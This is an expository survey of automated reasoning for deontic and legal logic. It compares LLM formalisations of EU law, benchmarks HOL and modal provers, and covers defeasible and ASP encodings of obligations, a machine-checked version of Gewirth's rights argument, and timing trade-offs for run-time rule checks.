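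In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compare translations with one another instead of with a correct version. They asked nine frontier language models to formalise ten provisions of European law, including the right to erasure. For each provision, each model produced a tree that determines whether the provision applies, with conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations.

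To compare two trees, another language model first matches conditions that have the same meaning. A solver for propositional logic then finds every minimal combination of facts on which the trees disagree. A language model turns selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge. The lawyer doesn't need to read any formulas, and the stories focus on cases where the choice of translation affects the outcome.

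Even trees with very similar structures often gave different answers for the same case. The models were evenly split on whether the European Union's artificial intelligence law prohibits a law enforcement system that uses biometric data to sort people by race. Legal commentators also disagree about this, so the split may reflect an ambiguity in the law's text.

The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the conditions are matched. Vernie and Grabmair could check whether the matching was stable across runs, but not whether it was correct, because no agreed answer exists and two lawyers might match the conditions differently. The trees also contain no deontic operators, so all these disagreements arise before anyone has chosen a deontic logic.

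## General-purpose provers against specialised ones

Steen and Fuenmayor's proposal works only if general-purpose provers for higher-order logic (HOL) are good enough at solving the problems people formalise, whichever deontic logic the rules use. Specialised provers accept fewer problems, but they may solve more of the ones they accept, or solve them faster.

### Which problems each prover accepts

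SDL is a good place to compare the two approaches, because it is the modal logic KD, and logicians have written several provers for modal logics. Steen and Sutcliffe connected three of them to the TPTP tools, alongside Leo-III:

| Prover | Quantifiers | Modal logics | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSP | None | All those in the TPTP standard | Not relevant |
| nanoCoP-M and MleanCoP | Over individuals | KD, KT, S4 and S5 | Constant, cumulative or varying |
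| Leo-III | Over individuals, predicates and sets | All those in the TPTP standard | Constant, cumulative, decreasing or varying |

S4 and S5 are stronger logics, used mostly for necessity and knowledge. With cumulative domains, whatever exists at a world also exists at every world accessible from it, and decreasing domains reverse this. An illegally constructed building exists at the actual world but at no acceptable one, so modelling it requires decreasing or varying domains.

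KSP lacks quantifiers, but Chisholm's sentences and the rules about Peter's data don't need them, so KSP can handle the SDL versions of both.

nanoCoP-M and MleanCoP have a more awkward restriction, which is that they treat every assumption as local. The fact that returning the car by noon requires leaving by eleven, r → l, has to hold in the acceptable worlds too. A user can get round this by entering both r → l and O(r → l), which is enough as long as no formula puts one O inside another.

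Leo-III accepts almost everything in the standard, except names that refer to different things in different worlds. It therefore can't represent the committee that has four members but ought to have an odd number. Of the modal provers listed in *Solving QMLTP Problems by Translation to Higher-order Logic* (Steen, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2022), only GQML allows such names.

### What the comparisons found

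QMLTP is a library of test problems in modal logic with quantifiers. Steen and colleagues combined 580 of its problems with 20 versions of modal logic and translated the 11,600 resulting problems into HOL. They gave nine HOL provers up to 180 seconds of processor time per problem. For the modal provers, they used published figures from earlier runs, in which MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M had 100 seconds. The table gives the number of theorems each program proved in KD. Zipperposition had the best overall result among the HOL provers.

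| Domains | nanoCoP-M | MleanCoP | Zipperposition | Leo-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 230 | 224 | 202 | 201 |
| Cumulative | 213 | 207 | 138 | 134 |
| Varying | 193 | 186 | 121 | 115 |

The specialists won everywhere. With constant domains nanoCoP-M proved 14% more theorems than Zipperposition, and with varying domains 60% more.

At least part of the larger gap, however, came from the translation rather than the provers. QMLTP assumes that a name used at a world refers to something that exists there. The translation left this assumption out, so some theorems of the original logic were no longer theorems in HOL, and no prover could have proved them. The translation was therefore unfaithful, but a table of results does not distinguish this problem from a slow prover.

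In a 2024 version of the study, Steen and colleagues corrected the translation and repeated the comparison with a limit of 60 seconds. They also translated the problems into first-order logic, and ran model finders as well as provers. The modal provers accept four of the logics, each with three kinds of domain, which makes 6,960 tests:

| Program | Theorems proved | Non-theorems refuted | Total |
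|---|---|---|---|
| MleanCoP | 3,338 | 1,533 | 4,871 |
| nanoCoP-M | 2,892 | 1,606 | 4,498 |
| Leo-III, on the HOL translation | 3,262 | 0 | 3,262 |
| Nitpick, on the HOL translation | 0 | 2,385 | 2,385 |
| Vampire, on the first-order translation | 3,345 | 1,890 | 5,235 |

Leo-III alone is not good enough, since it refuted nothing. Refutation matters a lot for questions about rules, because people often need to know that a duty does not follow. Leo-III and Nitpick together solved 5,647 problems, more than the two modal provers' combined 5,064.

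The best single program was Vampire, a general-purpose prover for classical logic, which worked on the first-order translation. So the results support translating modal problems into classical logic, but they don't show that the classical logic has to be HOL. Once the definitions are unfolded, an SDL problem without quantifiers over predicates can be expressed in first-order logic.

HOL did have an advantage on 20 problems with several modal operators, the form a set of rules takes when Alice and Bob each have their own obligation operator. The HOL tools together solved all 20. Vampire solved 19 using the first-order translation, and the modal provers solved 17 of the 19 they accept.

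The choice of HOL prover also matters. In the 2022 tests, the totals ranged from 1,463 theorems for the weakest prover to 4,059 for Zipperposition. The choice of translation matters too. In S5, one can require the accessibility relation to be an equivalence relation or let every world be accessible from every other. The same formulas are theorems either way, but the nine provers between them proved 1,241 with the first description and 1,454 with the second. The usual embedding of system E already defines its box in the second, simpler way.

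### Few of the test problems are about rules

Of QMLTP's 580 problems, 245 are classical problems in a modal encoding, 245 test the syntax of modal logic, and 80 contain no modal operators. Only 10 come from applications. In KD, the HOL provers found 607 theorems across four kinds of domain in the 2022 tests, and 9 of these came from applications. A prover could do well on this library and still do badly on a statute, where most of the rules are irrelevant to any given question and it has to find the few that matter.

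Steen and Sutcliffe count 215 non-classical problems in version 9.1.0 of TPTP, the main library for automated provers. All are in ordinary modal logic with a single box, and only 17 use KD. KSP did best on the 52 problems without quantifiers, solving 21, compared with 18 for Vampire on the first-order translation and 6 for Leo-III. Leo-III proved 84 of the 107 theorems with quantifiers over individuals. nanoCoP-M and MleanCoP proved 5 each, but they accept at most 25 of the library's first-order problems.

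None of these problems tests a dyadic logic such as system E or Carmo and Jones's. A shared prover would be most useful for these logics, because they have few provers of their own. For E, provers could easily be compared by running the same questions through a SAT solver, with Rozplokhas's bound as the size limit, and through Leo-III and Nitpick. Collecting a few hundred sets of rules with answers that people agree on would be harder.

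### Defeasible reasoners

Defeasible logic has its own reasoners, such as SPINdle. They are fast because the rules have a simple form. Each rule has a list of conditions and one conclusion, and each of these is a basic sentence or its negation, possibly marked as an obligation. The reasoner starts from the facts and crosses off each condition once it is settled, without having to return to it.

Michael Maher proved in 2001 that the time needed to draw every conclusion from a propositional defeasible theory grows in proportion to the theory's length. In system E, deciding whether a formula is a theorem is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. For HOL, no time limit is enough to settle every problem.

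Besides being faster, SPINdle computes all the conclusions, so users don't have to guess which duties to ask about. It also always finishes, so if it doesn't derive a duty to erase some data, the rules and facts don't support one. If a HOL prover stops after 60 seconds without an answer, the question remains open.

The simple form excludes some ordinary rules. A driver in fog must use low beams or fog lights, but a defeasible rule can't have "low beams or fog lights" as its conclusion. A librarian who remembers only that a book was late or damaged can't enter that as a fact. Maher's result also assumes rules without variables, so 30 rules about each of a million customers become 30 million rules, which take a long but predictable time to process.

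### Obligations as constraints in answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is another way to handle rules with exceptions. A solver takes a program of rules and looks for its answer sets, each describing a possible world that the rules support. ASP has two kinds of negation. `-go` means that you definitely don't go, while `not go` means only that nothing establishes that you do.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* treats an obligation as a constraint on answer sets. "You ought to go" becomes:

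```
:- not go.
```

This line rejects every answer set that doesn't contain `go`. It never adds `go` to an answer set, so a duty to go can't be mistaken for the fact that you go. A prohibition on going is `:- not -go.`, and a permission to go is `:- -go.`

As it stands, the constraint leaves no room for breaking the rule, because the program would have no answer set if you stayed at home. The paper therefore gives the obligation a condition that switches it off. Chisholm's set becomes:

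```
ignore_obligation :- not go, not ignore_obligation.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
ignore_obligation :- -go.
-go.
```

If you don't go, and nothing else in the program establishes `ignore_obligation`, the first line makes `ignore_obligation` true on the condition that it isn't true, which no answer set can satisfy. The fourth line establishes `ignore_obligation` separately when you stay at home, so the first line no longer causes a contradiction. If the solver can choose whether you tell the neighbours, it finds one answer set, in which you stay at home and don't tell them. This is the right advice, and `ignore_obligation` records the breach.

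The method also handles Horty's asparagus example. Being served asparagus lifts the ban on eating with your fingers, while a separate rule about napkins stays in force. Unlike system E, the method does not produce a ban on serving you asparagus.

It handles further breaches less well. If you stay at home and tell the neighbours you are coming, the third line rejects the only candidate, and the program has no answer set. Likewise, the paper's program for gentle murder has no answer set in which Smith murders Jones violently. The programmer has to foresee each possible breach and give it its own switch.

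In a longer example from the paper, Jones borrows a car and must return it by noon with the battery charged. The program lists excuses, such as illness or a wrecked car. If Jones falls ill at eight and returns the car at two, the solver identifies the failure to return it by noon and prints a tree of the facts that explain it. But if he forgot the time, no excuse applies and there is no answer set. The failed query shows that something is wrong, but without an answer set there is no tree to identify the broken rule.

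The program also gives a planner little help. If the last line of the Chisholm program is removed so that the solver can choose whether you go, it finds two answer sets. In one you go and tell the neighbours, and in the other you do neither. The solver accepts both, and only the label `ignore_obligation` distinguishes them. The paper mentions an alternative by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter that uses soft constraints to rank the answer sets, which brings back something like a betterness relation.

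*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* argues that the old paradoxes are no longer paradoxes under its encoding. For the Good Samaritan this is too optimistic. The duty that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him turns into two constraints, one of which rejects every world without a robbery. The paper's other version, `:- rob, not help.`, works, but it is the familiar reply that the robbery should be outside the obligation. The question of scope disappears altogether, because O(go → tell) and go → O(tell) both become `:- go, not tell.`

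The formal translation covers only propositional rules with one simple conclusion, and it doesn't allow an obligation inside another obligation. An appendix adds variables for people, cars and times, and enough arithmetic to check that the battery has lost less than 5% of its charge. These variables range only over individuals, so the encoding can't express a rule about every property a person might have or every purpose a person might pursue.

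### Gewirth's argument for rights

Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being does quantify over purposes, which makes it a good test of what HOL can add. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller summarise its main steps from the agent's own point of view:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
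4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, which means that others have a duty not to interfere.
6. So every agent who acts for purposes has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting moral principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. Some people have since proposed building it into advanced AI systems to make them respect human rights. To formalise it, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added contexts of speech and quantifiers to Carmo and Jones's logic. No prover in the earlier comparisons was built for the combined logic, and writing one for a single argument would hardly be worthwhile.

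Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop, and automated provers can find the details of each step. The check shows that the last step, from "I" to everybody, needs no moral premise, as Gewirth insisted. The proof makes no special assumptions about who is speaking, so it works for any speaker. This relies on the notion of validity used in the logic of contexts.

The steps before that needed help. The original argument doesn't state some of the premises that the proof uses:

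| Added premise | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| If something is possible, it ought to be the case given that it is necessarily good for an agent. | Turns "good for me" into an obligation |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. | Turns a duty about my well-being into a duty to keep it possible |
| Somebody interferes with something exactly when it isn't possible. | Turns that duty into a duty of non-interference |

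The first of these premises contains most of the argument's moral content. Even if I have every reason to want my own freedom, it doesn't obviously follow that you have a reason to respect it. Carmo and Jones's obligation operator O isn't indexed to a particular agent, so once the premise turns my good into an obligation, the obligation applies to everybody. Philosophers who reject Gewirth's argument at this step can now identify the line of the formalisation they reject.

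The premise about interference is hard to accept as written. It implies that if an earthquake makes my well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it. Step 3 is also disputable, because a hunger striker pursues a purpose by giving up well-being. Isabelle can't settle either issue, since it verifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

The consistency check is also limited, because the model Nitpick found for the axioms has only one speaker's context, one person and two worlds. This model shows that the axioms don't contradict one another, but they are supposed to describe the rights people have against each other. A further search for a model with at least two people would be worthwhile.

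Finally, Kjos-Hanssen's objection to Carmo and Jones's logic also applies to the underlying logic here, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose because they considered it immune to the known paradoxes about broken duties. If nobody ought to interfere with my freedom, then whenever somebody does interfere, anything still possible becomes obligatory, including killing me. Anyone who wants a machine to follow the principle should therefore replace the logic first. Much of the formalisation could remain, but somebody would have to recheck the steps that rely on Carmo and Jones's conditions.

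### A logic with no finite models

HOL's tools have a weakness in finding models that more computing time can't fix. A student embedded temporal STIT (short for "seeing to it that"), a logic of action and time, in HOL but got no response from Isabelle's model finders. Such a logic is useful for law because most duties fall on particular people and have deadlines.

The translation was not at fault. Temporal STIT has only infinite models, and three harmless assumptions about time are enough to cause this:

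- Every moment has a later moment.
- If one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third.
- No moment is later than itself.

Every moment has a later one, and moving to later moments never leads back to an earlier one, because that moment would then be later than itself. Any model therefore has infinitely many moments, so a program that tries models with two moments, then three, then four will search forever.

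Provers still work on such a logic, so a user can derive duties from a set of rules. But Nitpick can't show that the rules are consistent or that a duty doesn't follow. If the rules contained a hidden contradiction, any duty could be derived from them, and no model search would reveal the problem. A user can instead define an infinite model in Isabelle, for instance with the natural numbers as moments, and prove that it satisfies the rules. The user could also drop the assumption that every moment has a later one, but this changes the logic. Specialised programs for some simpler logics of time avoid the difficulty by describing an endless future as a finite repeating pattern.

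### Design, audit and run-time checks

People who design a logic or draft a set of rules ask questions about the logic itself, such as whether it needs a transitive ranking or which premise an absurd duty depends on. They often change their definitions and can usually wait a minute for an answer or try a simpler question. HOL tools suit this work well, and none of the specialised programs compared here can replace them. KSP can't compare SDL with system E, and SPINdle can't prove anything about defeasible logic as a whole.

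An audit examines past events, so speed is rarely the main concern. The auditor needs to prove breaches, refute false accusations and show the reasoning to somebody who may disagree with it. For a few disputed cases, a HOL prover with a model finder is sensible, particularly if the rules need a dyadic logic. For SDL, adding KSP or Vampire would be better. Running several programs also helps to catch mistakes. Steen and colleagues found in their experiments that the official answers to QMLTP's problems with several modal operators appeared to be wrong. A company with millions of records could use a defeasible reasoner to find the suspicious ones and run the slower tools only on those.

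Run-time checks are different because the system has to do something when time runs out. Suppose the prover in the smart home described by Benzmüller and colleagues hasn't finished checking a proposed action after 30 seconds. The home can block the action or allow it. Blocking is reasonable if the action is to send personal data to an advertiser, but not if it is to call the fire brigade. SPINdle is a better choice here if the rules fit its simple form. An ASP program can also work if someone has tested that it still has an answer set after every kind of violation.

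When the rules don't fit, it may be possible to run the HOL tools in advance. A home whose rules depend on 12 yes-or-no facts has only 4,096 possible situations. At one minute each, checking a proposed action in all of them would take less than three days on one computer. The home could then look up the answer in a table, and a person could decide beforehand what it should do in any situation where the prover and the model finder both failed.
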